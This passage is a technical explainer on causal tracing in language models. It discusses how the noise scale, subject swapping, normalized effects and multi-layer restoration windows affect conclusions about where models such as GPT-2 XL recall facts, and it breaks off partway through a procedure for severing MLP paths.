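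An independent replication on GPT-2 XL, the Alignment Forum post *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, used even stronger noise. The level was 0.5, or about eleven standard deviations, because many of the prompts were easy for the model and weaker noise did too little damage. Stronger noise widened the range of probabilities across the restored states and gave sharper, more even heatmaps, but it also hid intermediate values. Restoring some states was more likely to look strongly harmful when the noise was very weak, and some states that had helped at lower levels began to hurt when it was very strong. The author saw no principled way to choose the level.

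The post's averages nevertheless held up under moderate changes in noise. For factual prompts, the information reached the last token at around layers 25 to 35, a range that includes the attention peak Meng and colleagues found near layer 32 with much weaker noise. This supports the position of the late site across a wide range of noise scales. It is weaker evidence about the early site, because the noised subject was usually a single token, and restoring the early states of the only damaged token is bound to help. The dataset was also small, with about 40 prompts in three categories, only one of which was factual recall.

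### Weak noise and the normalized effect

Restoring a state can usually recover no more probability than the noise removed, so weak noise shrinks every indirect effect. In a hypothetical example, the correct answer has a probability of 30% without noise. Strong noise lowers it to 10%, and restoring a certain state raises it to 20%, an indirect effect of 10 percentage points. Weak noise lowers it only to 28%, and restoring the same state might raise it to 29%, an effect of one point. The state recovers half the loss in both cases, but the smaller effect would be barely visible on a heatmap with a fixed colour scale.

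Dividing by the total effect puts the two cases on the same scale:

$$\mathrm{NE} = \frac{P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]}.$$

This normalized effect is 50% in both. Hase and colleagues use the same ratio and call it the fractional tracing effect. Park and Jo adopted it because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs varied widely across the models they compared.

The ratio becomes unstable when the total effect is small. Suppose the noise lowers the probability of the invented fact only from 30% to 29.5%, and a restored run gives 31%. The normalized effect is 1.5 divided by 0.5, or 300%. If another draw of noise raises the probability to 30.5%, the same restored value gives −100%, even though restoring the state made the correct answer more likely. The ratio also divides any error in the restored probability by the total effect, so an error of one point changes the result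 by 5 percentage points when the total effect is 20 points, and by 100 when it is one point.

When Park and Jo compared models at similar levels of confidence, they dropped facts with a clean probability below 10%, because those probabilities have little room to fall. Small groups still gave uneven results. In LLaMA-3-8B, the peak normalized effect was 71% for facts with clean probabilities between 10% and 20%, 45% for those between 20% and 30%, and 71% again for the next group. Park and Jo attribute the dip to chance, since the 20% to 30% group contained only 32 facts.

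*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how the presentation of a source affects a model's numerical estimates, keeps the unstable cases but limits their influence by replacing values below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. Lu and colleagues instead screen the facts in advance and keep only those on which the noise has a clear effect. Screening prevents tiny denominators, but the results describe only facts whose answers the noise can disturb.

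Another option is to average the indirect and total effects separately and divide once at the end. The result is stable but gives more weight to facts with large total effects. Suppose restoration recovers 45 of 90 lost points for one fact and 2 of 2 for another. The average of the two normalized effects is 75%, while the ratio of the averages is 51%. Both figures are valid, so researchers need to state which one they report.

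### A noise sweep from 2026

Lu and colleagues varied the noise from one to four standard deviations in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through a few of many small MLP subnetworks called experts. For 128 facts, they restored one expert's contribution in layer 44 at the last token of the prompt. They then measured the difference between the logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) of the correct object and a chosen wrong one.

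| Noise scale | Mean drop from noise | Mean recovery | Recovery as share of drop | Facts with positive recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% | 43% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% | 55% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% | 66% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% | 67% |

The shares are calculated from the two averages. Recovery grew almost fivefold from the weakest noise to the strongest but stayed close to 8% of the drop, so in this case dividing by the drop removed nearly all of the dependence on noise scale. The drop itself rose steeply between one and two standard deviations and then levelled off, much as the cosine does. Increasing the noise from three to four standard deviations made little difference to any column.

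The average recovery at one standard deviation was small but clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.17. Weak noise therefore seems to work better here than in GPT-2 XL, perhaps partly because of the choice of measure. A probability close to 100% hardly changes when the logits first begin to shift. In the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" has a clean probability of 97.6%. If its logit fell by 1.26 relative to every other token's, its probability would still be 92%, while a fall of 5.70 would reduce it to 12%.

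The sweep does not show whether the location of a peak depends on the noise level. Lu and colleagues selected the facts, the layer and the expert using noise at three standard deviations, then kept those choices fixed when they changed the scale. Testing this would require a full map of tokens and layers at each noise level.

### Shared noise draws

Using the same noise in the corrupted and restored runs, as Arora's code does, usually makes the estimated indirect effect more precise. For $M$ draws of noise, with $R$ the restored probability and $C$ the corrupted one, the variance of the estimated effect for a single fact is

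$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}) = \frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, C)\Big).$$

With separate draws, the covariance between the two probabilities is zero. With shared draws it is usually positive, because unusually damaging noise tends to lower both. Suppose each probability varies between draws with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. For a single pair of runs, the variance of their difference is then 50 with separate noise and 5 with shared noise. Sharing the noise therefore reduces the variance as much as running ten times as many separate draws, without extra computation.

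A shared draw can still be unusual. Meng and colleagues used ten draws for each fact, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* uses ten for each condition. Lu and colleagues used only one, seeded from the fact's record number, and list the lack of repeated draws as a limitation. A single draw is a bigger problem for a heatmap of one sentence than for an average over hundreds of facts, where errors from independent noise largely cancel.

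Repeated draws also make the ratio more stable, provided the experimenter averages the probabilities over the draws before dividing. Otherwise, one draw that barely damages the subject can outweigh the other nine.

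## Does the middle-layer peak remain when the subject is swapped instead of noised?

At least in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers hardly stands out when the experimenter replaces the subject with another real one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports this result from a direct comparison of swapping and noising.

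The rest of the procedure stays the same. The two subjects need the same number of tokens so that every clean state has a matching position. Swapping avoids having to choose a noise scale or average over random draws. It also gives the corrupted run a definite wrong answer, in this case Rome.

### The comparison in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues, matching prompts of equal length with different answers. One pair is about the sports of Honus Wagner and Don Shula, and another is about the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers a mean probability of 49.0% (the main text calls this an accuracy, but the appendix shows it is a probability), compared with 27.0% for the original 1,000 facts.

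Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP modules at the last subject token and moved this window up through the layers. Noising the subject produced a clear peak near layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found theirs, but swapping the subject did not. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with swapping, and GPT-2 Large showed the same kind of gap. Both corruptions also gave large effects in the first three layers, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because GPT-2's first MLP module strongly affects the output on any task.

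The gap appears with two different measures. One is the probability of the correct object. The other is the logit difference, the logit of the correct object $o$ minus that of the swapped subject's object $o'$:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(o) - \mathrm{logit}(o').$$

They divide the recovery in this quantity by the drop that the corruption caused, as with the normalized effect.

That division makes the gap harder to attribute to scale. On clean prompts the logit difference averaged 6.85. Every pair runs in both directions, so swapping takes the average to −6.85, a drop of 13.7. Noise that erased the subject completely would leave it near zero, a drop about half as large. If the modules' contributions simply added up, restoring a window after a swap would remove a push towards Kyoto as well as add one towards Paris. The recovery would then be twice as large, as is the drop, so the normalized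 peaks would be equally high. They are not, so the model's nonlinear parts must respond differently to the restored outputs in the two cases, though there is disagreement about why.

### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also restored MLP windows at every token of the prompt. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

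| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapping | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and logit difference, the summed effect is larger at the middle subject tokens than at the last one. In the other three combinations of corruption method and measure, it is larger at the last token, and the ratio of last to middle is higher with swapping than with noise on either measure. Swapping therefore makes the effect more even across layers but concentrates it more on the last subject token. The sums include the first few layers, where effects are large for other reasons, so these ratios are weak evidence about the middle layers in particular.

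Measuring effects in probability probably makes the strongest site stand out more because of how a model converts logits into probabilities. Suppose the correct object has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run. Raising its logit by 1 relative to every other token's adds 1.7 percentage points, while raising it by 4 adds 34.5, so a fourfold difference in logits becomes a twentyfold difference in probability. If the object starts at 8.5% instead, the gains are 11.7 and 75 points, a ratio of about 6. A corruption that pushes the correct object's probability closer to zero therefore exaggerates the contrast more, which may be why the choice of measure matters more under swapping.

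Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by any component that raises both candidate answers equally. It can also reveal components that work against the correct answer, which probability may miss because it cannot fall below zero. In a task described below, swapping left the correct answer with an average probability of 3%, so no component could lower it by more than 3 points, and the probability metric missed one of two attention heads that earlier work had shown to hurt performance. Noise left the correct answer at about 13%, and the metric detected both heads.

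Noising a prompt doesn't supply a specific wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the swapped prompt. Lu and colleagues made a similar compromise in their noise sweep, taking wrong answers from CounterFact (for example, Milan instead of Virginia as the location of Virginia State Route 33).

### The case against noise

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data, which disrupts its normal internal computation. If so, a restored run would measure both how well a state reverses that disruption and where the model recalls the fact.

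Their evidence comes from a different task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small. The prompt is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the correct continuation is Mary, the indirect object. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that produce this answer. A few late heads, called Name Movers, attend to a name and copy it to the output. The S-Inhibition heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the name that occurs twice.

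Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either by swapping it for "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or by adding noise to its embedding. On 500 clean prompts, the Name Movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. The swap kept this pattern but reversed the two names' roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on the original right name and 0.21 on the other.

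The near-even split is weak evidence by itself that the heads malfunctioned. Without information about which name occurred twice, the model has no basis for favouring either, so the split would appear even if every head worked perfectly. But the two names' shares add up to only 0.47, less than the right name alone received in the clean run.

The repair test is more persuasive. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads brought the normalized logit difference to 1.04 after a swap, a full recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise. These heads carry the signal that the corruption removed, so the shortfall suggests that noise also damages the Name Movers' input by some other route. A head in the first layer, which receives the noise directly, also behaved unexpectedly. It normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise it largely stopped doing so, and restoring it made the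 answer worse on all three measures, though less so on the logit difference.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping picked out four heads that more detailed studies had already identified, while noise gave scattered results that mostly disagreed with those studies.

None of this evidence tests factual recall, and Zhang and Nanda call it tentative. They say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. Noise also doesn't always give the sharper peak. They tested GPT-J on simple arithmetic problems, restoring one MLP output at a time at the prompt's last token. Swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noising them for addition and subtraction, while the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. They recommend swapping where possible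 and using noise when a prompt has no suitable partner of equal length.

### What the two subjects share

The peak may also be lower because a swap traces only the difference between two prompts, a limit that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If "Angela Merkel is the leader of" becomes "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss any that respond to political leaders in general, or that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

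Wagner and Shula are both American sportsmen. If middle-layer MLP modules add "sportsman" to the hidden state before or alongside "baseball", a swap leaves "sportsman" in place, while noise removes both. The higher peak under noise could then include general information about what kind of thing the subject is, which a model may need to find the specific fact. On this interpretation, the two corruptions measure different things and neither peak is wrong. Zhang and Nanda's experiment does not test this, but comparing closely related subject pairs with distant ones would be a start. Their dataset already has some distant pairs, such as Afghanistan and the Swiss mountain Schreckhorn in a question about continents.

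This explanation is limited because the gap between noising and swapping remains when measured by logit difference, where information that raises "baseball" and "football" equally cancels out. Such shared information could still matter indirectly if later layers need it before they can use the other information.

A swap may also lower the peak because the new subject competes with the original one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an internal value. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing adds false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or leave it with a combination of values it never met in training. Noise risks the second outcome, and a swap deliberately produces the first, for example by making the model treat the Eiffel Tower as the Kinkakuji Temple. When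 the experimenter then restores five MLP outputs, every other layer at that token is still processing the temple, and the restored outputs have to outweigh the effect of those layers.

### Tests since 2023

Li and Janson tried to delete the subject while adding as little false information as possible. In GPT-2 XL they replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, which they trained so that the restored runs came as close as possible to the clean ones. The constant reduced the mean probability of the correct object from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% under noise. They then restored windows of five modules and measured how much of the lost probability came back at the best layer:

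| Restored outputs | Noise | Learned constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLP, last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |
| Attention, last prompt token | 20.2% | 42.6% |

When a learned constant replaces the noise, the MLP modules still matter across the subject, but the last subject token alone accounts for much less of the recovery. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the last subject token is not a uniquely important site. The late site doubles in strength. A learned constant, like a noised embedding, is not a real word, so the off-distribution objection still partly applies. Still, two quite different replacements for noise both weaken the MLP peak at the last subject token.

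*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compares noise with neutral words on a different task, in which triggers make a model change language. Noise produced degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases, including repeated characters and fragments of code. Such a broken baseline can inflate recovery percentages. If a restored run falls 2 logits short of the clean result, it has recovered 50% of a 4-logit drop but 75% of an 8-logit one. Every structural finding still held when neutral words replaced the noise, so noise seems to have distorted the size of the effects in this study more than their location.

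Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, first used noise to find important states in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each. The states that carried the subject were at the subject's own tokens in layers 0 to 14. They then replaced those states with the ones from another real subject and checked whether the answer changed to match. They report that it did so well enough to treat the states as a separable input to recall. This supports the broad location found with noise, but it doesn't show whether there is a peak within those fifteen layers.

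Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (June 2026) ran the most detailed swapping experiment in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 CounterFact facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for a small set of layers that had to process the real subject for the model to keep its answer, while the layers in between received a swapped subject of the same type and token count. Most facts needed several layers. The set skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of facts in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen. If retrieval is also this spread out in GPT-2 XL, restoring a few adjacent layers under swapping should produce a low, broad profile.

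Hochman and colleagues also checked whether the swapped content affected their results. For most facts, they had found a backup set of layers deeper than the first. In LLaMA, the backup computation finished at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received a swapped state, and at 17.7 when they received a copy of the real subject's earlier state. In Qwen, the averages were 18.1 and 20.9. The number of layers needed hardly changed. They suspect that the conflicting subject forces the model to compute the answer earlier. So a swap can shift the apparent depth of a computation, which is one of the main things causal tracing is meant to reveal.

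A swapped prompt is natural text, but once the experimenter restores a state, the run mixes states from two subjects, a combination that may never occur in ordinary text. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a geometric example to show how combining parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle at a distance of about $1.41r$ from the origin. They also measured departures from natural states in three common intervention methods that add no noise.

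Grant and colleagues stress that a departure can be harmless if later layers ignore it. It becomes a problem if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, because the right answer may then return for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two cases are hard to tell apart because nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. A full recovery after a swap therefore cannot prove that the model normally works that way, though the swap at least starts from a prompt that the model can process normally.

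## What changes when a window of layers is restored instead of one?

Restoring several adjacent layers together makes the effects large enough to see, but the plot no longer shows which layer they came from. The combined effect can also be much larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Both points matter for GPT-2 XL, because most of the evidence for the role of MLP modules at the early site comes from windows of ten layers.

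### One state, one output or ten outputs

A hidden state is a running sum, so its peak effect at layer 15 of the last subject token does not show where the model retrieved the fact. If the MLP in layer 18 retrieves the city, restoring the state at layer 15 will still have a strong effect, because layer 18 then receives a nearly clean input and can retrieve the city as usual. The retrieval could equally have happened in layer 10, whose output is already part of the sum.

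The MLP output of layer 15 is one of 32 additions to the hidden state that enters layer 16, two from each of layers 0 to 15. If the experimenter restores it alone, the other 31 stay corrupted, so layer 16 still receives a mostly corrupted input. Meng and colleagues took the negligible effect of restoring single outputs as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten layers at a time. Park and Jo used a ten-layer window in 2026 for the same reason.

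| Restored at one token, plotted at layer 15 | Clean additions put back | Modules that still compute at that token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | All 32 from layers 0 to 15, plus the embedding | Everything from layer 16 |
| One MLP output | One, from layer 15 | Everything from layer 16 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Ten, from layers 11 to 20 | Attention in layers 11 to 20, everything from layer 21 |

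In the last row, the experimenter replaces the outputs of the ten MLP modules with their outputs from the clean run, so whatever the modules compute in the restored run has no effect. Each module had a clean input in the clean run, so the clean output of layer 20 also reflects what the model did at that token in layers 0 to 19. A large effect shows that the ten vectors together help the rest of the model to answer, but not that these modules could retrieve the fact from the damaged input.

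Windows are less useful for whole hidden states at one token, because the last restored state overwrites the effects of the earlier ones at that position. The earlier states can only influence other tokens that attend to that position before the last restored layer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read bar charts, still restores whole states in windows of two and four layers. It does this to check whether information spread over neighbouring layers remains recoverable for longer than single-layer tests suggest.

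### One decisive layer lights up ten positions

Suppose that only the MLP output of layer $k$ matters. The window plotted at layer $l$ covers layers $l-4$ to $l+5$, so it contains layer $k$ whenever

$$l-4 \le k \le l+5, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k-5 \le l \le k+4.$$

If layer 17 is decisive, the plot shows the same strong effect at all ten positions from 12 to 21. Arora's code, with its window shifted by one layer, would show the effect from 13 to 22. A window with an odd number of layers avoids this ambiguity because it has a middle layer.

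Restoring a window of layers can produce a peak between two important layers. Suppose the window spans ten layers, layers 12 and 20 contribute equally, no other layer contributes anything, and the contributions add. Layer 12 raises the curve from position 7 to 16, and layer 20 raises it from 15 to 24. The curve is twice as high at positions 15 and 16, where the ranges overlap, so a reader would wrongly conclude that layers 15 and 16 matter most.

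More generally, if $e_j$ is the effect of restoring layer $j$ alone and the effects add up, the windowed effect $W(l)$ is a moving sum:

$$W(l) = \sum_{j=l-4}^{l+5} e_j, \qquad W(l+1) - W(l) = e_{l+6} - e_{l-4}.$$

Moving the window from position 17 to 18 drops layer 13 and adds layer 23. If layer 23 contributes less than layer 13, the curve turns down there, regardless of how much layer 17 contributes. So the position of a windowed peak depends on where the useful range of layers begins and ends, and is weak evidence about the layer in the middle.

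Neighbouring windows also share nine of their ten layers, which smooths the curve. Chance differences between layers would produce broad humps too, so a smooth hump alone doesn't show that the pattern is reliable.

The blur can distort attempts to select sharply localized facts. Hase and colleagues selected such facts in GPT-J using a window of five layers. They called a fact concentrated if no more than three layers besides the best one reached half of the best layer's effect, and 74 of their 652 facts qualified. But a fact that depended on exactly one middle layer would fail this test, because all five windows containing that layer would show about the same effect, giving four layers besides the best one. A fact that depended on one layer near the first or last could pass, because fewer windows would contain that layer.

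### How ten small effects become a large one

Windows can also exaggerate an effect's size because a model converts scores into probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, and the correct one has probability $p$ and log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds start at −3, a probability of 4.7%, and restoring any one of ten layers adds 0.4 to them, independently of the others. Restoring one layer raises the log-odds to −2.6 and the probability to 6.9%. Restoring all ten raises the log-odds to +1 and the probability to 73.1%.

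| Log-odds in the corrupted run | Probability in the corrupted run | Gain from one layer | Ten single gains added up | Gain from ten layers restored together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

In the first row, the joint gain is about three times the sum of the separate gains, although the layers do not interact. Their contributions to the log-odds add up to 4 in both cases. The probability hardly changes while it is close to zero, then rises quickly as the log-odds approach zero. Restoring any one layer leaves the probability close to zero, and only restoring all ten together raises the log-odds enough for it to rise quickly.

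In the other rows, the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. If the corrupted run leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.50, that probability can rise by at most 0.50, but the ten separate gains add up to 0.99. The joint gain is therefore about half the sum. The same ten layers can appear to reinforce or interfere with one another, depending on how far the corruption lowers the probability.

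In GPT-2 XL's corrupted runs, the correct object had an average probability of 8.47%, or log-odds of about −2.4. From that starting point, with two possible answers and the same ten layers, restoring the layers together would raise the probability by roughly twice the sum of their separate gains. This is only a rough guide, because the real model spreads probability over some 50,000 tokens and its starting probability varies between facts. Measuring effects in logit differences removes the distortion.

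### Joint effects compared with summed effects

Zhang and Nanda tested how much restoring a window of layers together exaggerates their effect in GPT-2 XL. Using their 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored each MLP output at the last subject token separately, then added up the effects of neighbouring layers to imitate a window. For a window of five layers, the summed value at layer 4 is the total of the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest summed value in the middle layers with the highest value from restoring the same number of layers together.

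| Window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
| --- | --- |
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

These figures come from noised subjects and effects measured in probability, as in the original experiment. Across the other combinations of window, measure and corruption method, the peak from restoring layers jointly was typically at least 20% higher than the peak from summing their individual effects. Some of those combinations use logit differences, so the conversion to probabilities probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The ratio between the two peaks does not grow steadily with window width, perhaps because a recovered probability has an upper limit that a sum lacks.

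The single-layer curve behind these sums has only a weak peak, at layer 15. The peak in the middle layers was weak or absent with other measures, or when subjects were swapped instead of noised. Zhang and Nanda conclude that windows tend to amplify a weak localization. Layer 15 lies within the range of layers 13 to 22 that gave Meng and colleagues their best result, so the window did not create the region, but the region's prominence depends heavily on the method.

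They suggest two reasons for the excess, both speculative. One is that a window blocks corruption. Restoring only the MLP output of layer 13 still leaves the MLP modules in layer 14 and above with a mostly damaged state, so they add damaged vectors that can outweigh the one clean vector. Restoring layers 13 to 22 together prevents those ten modules from adding anything damaged, although the attention modules still can, and the state that enters layer 13 remains noisy.

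The other possible reason is that the layers together do something none of them can do alone, such as strongly boosting the correct answer. Several layers might each supply part of what a later attention module needs to pick out the city, in which case one part would be useless without the others.

The published comparison cannot separate these two explanations. A possible test is to restore a single layer's output and set the other nine to a neutral value, such as their average over many prompts. This would keep out most of the damaged additions without supplying the clean ones. If the single layer's effect then rose sharply, blocked corruption would be the better explanation.

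Restoring a window can also have a smaller effect than the sum of its single-layer effects. Suppose the output of layer 13 only causes the MLP module in layer 14 to retrieve the city. Restoring either layer alone then recovers the same 10 points. The sum is 20, but restoring both layers recovers only 10. The excess that Zhang and Nanda measured is what remains after any such overlap.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for this. If $V(S)$ is the effect of intervening on a set of components $S$, then

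$$V(S) = \sum_{i \in S} V(\{i\}) \; + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} I(T),$$

where $I(T)$ is the interaction among the components in $T$. For two components it is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting both separate effects:

$$I(\{i,j\}) = V(\{i,j\}) - V(\{i\}) - V(\{j\}).$$

In the example, layers 13 and 14 have an interaction of −10 points. A window of ten layers has ten single effects and 1,013 possible interactions among pairs, triples and larger groups, so the effects of restoring each layer alone may not predict the effect of restoring all ten together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the formula for the reverse experiment, which puts corrupted values into a clean run, but the same algebra applies to restoration.

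Their measurements in GPT-2 small show how large interactions can be. The task was to choose the right name in a sentence about two people, and earlier work had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs it. Replacing the outputs of those heads with outputs from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is disabled. These results are for attention heads in a small model, so the numbers do not carry over to MLP windows, but they show that adding more components to an intervention can reduce its effect.

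### When single layers are enough

Meng and colleagues needed windows partly because they corrupted the subject with noise. Li and Janson compared windows of one, five and nine layers in GPT-2 XL, both with noise added to the subject's embeddings and with a learned constant replacing them. With the constant, restoring the attention output of layer 30, 32 or 34 alone at the last prompt token recovered more than 8% of the lost probability, far more than restoring the other layers did. All three are within layers 28 to 37, the range that gave Meng and colleagues their largest attention effect.

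The constant also reduced background recovery, which averaged 1.7% for five-layer attention windows centred on layers 15 to 23, compared with 7.0% under noise. Under noise, most components had a small positive effect, and restoring a window combines these small effects with the larger ones. The constant has its own bias, because Li and Janson trained it to make the restored runs succeed. Still, the experiment shows that a negligible single-layer effect under noise does not prove that a layer is unimportant.

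The three strong layers are not adjacent, which casts doubt on another assumption behind windows, that layers that work together are close to one another. A contiguous window misses such layers if they are far apart, and it always includes any layers between the ones it captures. Li and Janson suggest choosing combinations of layers by their individual effects instead. In swapping experiments on LLaMA and Qwen, Hochman and colleagues also found sets of layers that often had gaps.

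A more recent study used single layers to check a windowed result. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words anywhere in a text. They corrupted the subject by masking it and reported normalized effects. A ten-layer window produced two peaks on the subject tokens, at layers 0 to 8 and at layers 18 to 25, and MLP modules dominated both. They then examined the layers within each peak one by one:

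| Restored | Normalized effect |
| --- | --- |
| Any single MLP output within the two peaks | About 0.03 or less |
| Attention output of layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 together | 0.781 |
| Attention output of layer 0 and MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

Restoring the eight MLP outputs together recovered more than three times the most their separate effects could add up to, about 0.24. When the attention output of layer 0 was also restored, the total effect was slightly less than the sum of the MLP outputs' joint effect and the attention output's separate effect. So even within one model, whether a joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum can depend on which components are restored.

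Guo and colleagues call the later peak an artefact of adding up many small contributions. The single-layer test is not enough to establish this, because the early MLP modules also have tiny effects when restored separately, yet Guo and colleagues treat them as the place where the model looks up the fact. They therefore need other evidence for treating the two groups differently, and they offer a further analysis in which the later layers carry information onward but do not retrieve it again. The single-layer test did reveal the role of attention in layer 0.

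### Clipping at the first and last layers

Windows near either end of the model contain fewer layers. In GPT-2 XL, the window plotted at layer 4 has the full ten layers, 0 to 9, but the one plotted at layer 0 has only six, 0 to 5, and the one plotted at layer 47 has five. If larger windows usually recover more, the plot will favour the first and last positions with a complete window over those closer to the ends.

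Hase and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They located the peak of the MLP tracing curve for each of the 652 facts, using several window sizes. With a ten-layer window, many of the peaks clustered near layers 5 and 24, counting from 1. With smaller windows, these clusters moved towards layers 1 and 28. Hase and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to clipping, which shortens the window near the first and last layers. With the ten-layer window, the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10.

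If a fact depends mostly on the first layer, the restoration effect can therefore appear to peak at the fifth. The windows at the first five plotted positions all include the first layer, but the fifth window also includes the most other layers. If restoring those layers increases the effect, the fifth position will show the largest effect of the five.

Under the rule that Meng and colleagues used, nine positions have an incomplete window regardless of the number of layers, four at the bottom and five at the top. That is 19% of the positions in GPT-2 XL and 32% in GPT-J. Incomplete windows do not explain the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, because the window there runs from layer 13 to layer 22, far from both ends. They are more of a problem in models with fewer layers, where an early peak may be close to the first layer.

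When a window is cut short at the first or last layer, dividing its effect by the number of restored layers would not correct for the missing layers, because the effects of individual layers do not simply add up. It is safer to omit these incomplete windows or mark them on the plot, and to use single-layer restorations for the first and last layers.

### Reading and reporting a windowed plot

In GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22 together carry information that the rest of the model can use to recover about a third of the lost probability. This does not show that layer 17 alone recovers a third, or that all ten layers contribute. Windows that do not overlap, such as layers 3 to 12, 13 to 22 and 23 to 32, are best for comparing different depths.

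*Inside VLM Chart Reading* describes its own windows with similar care. It treats a windowed effect as the result of a new intervention, not as a sum or average of single-layer effects. It takes a larger effect as a sign of accumulated recovery, and not as evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing. It also gives each window's position as a fraction of the model's depth. For a window of $w$ layers starting at layer $s$ in a model with $L$ layers,

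$$d = \frac{s + (w-1)/2}{L-1}.$$

For layers 13 to 22 of GPT-2 XL, this gives 17.5/47, or 0.37. The fraction helps compare peak locations across models of different depths, but not window widths, because ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL and 36% of GPT-J. Peak heights are not comparable across window sizes either, because the effects in GPT-J grew as Hase and colleagues widened the window.

Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. Anyone publishing a windowed plot should state which layers each point covers and how they handled windows at the first and last layers. They should also show the single-layer curve and at least one other window size, ideally with logit differences as well as probabilities. If a peak moves when the window shrinks, the window partly determined its original position.

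To find out which layers within a window matter, an experimenter can restore the window repeatedly, leaving out a different layer each time. In the two-answer example that starts at −3, restoring nine of the ten layers gives a probability of 64.6% instead of 73.1%. Each layer therefore adds 8.5 points when the other nine are restored, but only 2.2 points when restored alone. This test can miss layers that duplicate one another, because leaving out either of two interchangeable layers changes nothing.

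## How does severing the MLP or attention path separate their roles?

Meng and colleagues restored a single hidden state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. If the correct answer no longer comes back, the restored state's effect depended on those MLP modules. Restoring a window of MLP outputs cannot show this dependence.

### The procedure

Let $i$ be the last subject token.

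1. Run the model on the noised prompt. Save the MLP output $m_{i*}^{(k)}$ at token $i$ for every layer $k$, and record the probability of the correct object.
2. With the same noise, carry out an ordinary restored run with the clean hidden state at token $i$ and layer $l$, and record the probability again.
3. Repeat step 2, but at every layer above $l$ overwrite the MLP output at token $i$ with the value saved in step 1.
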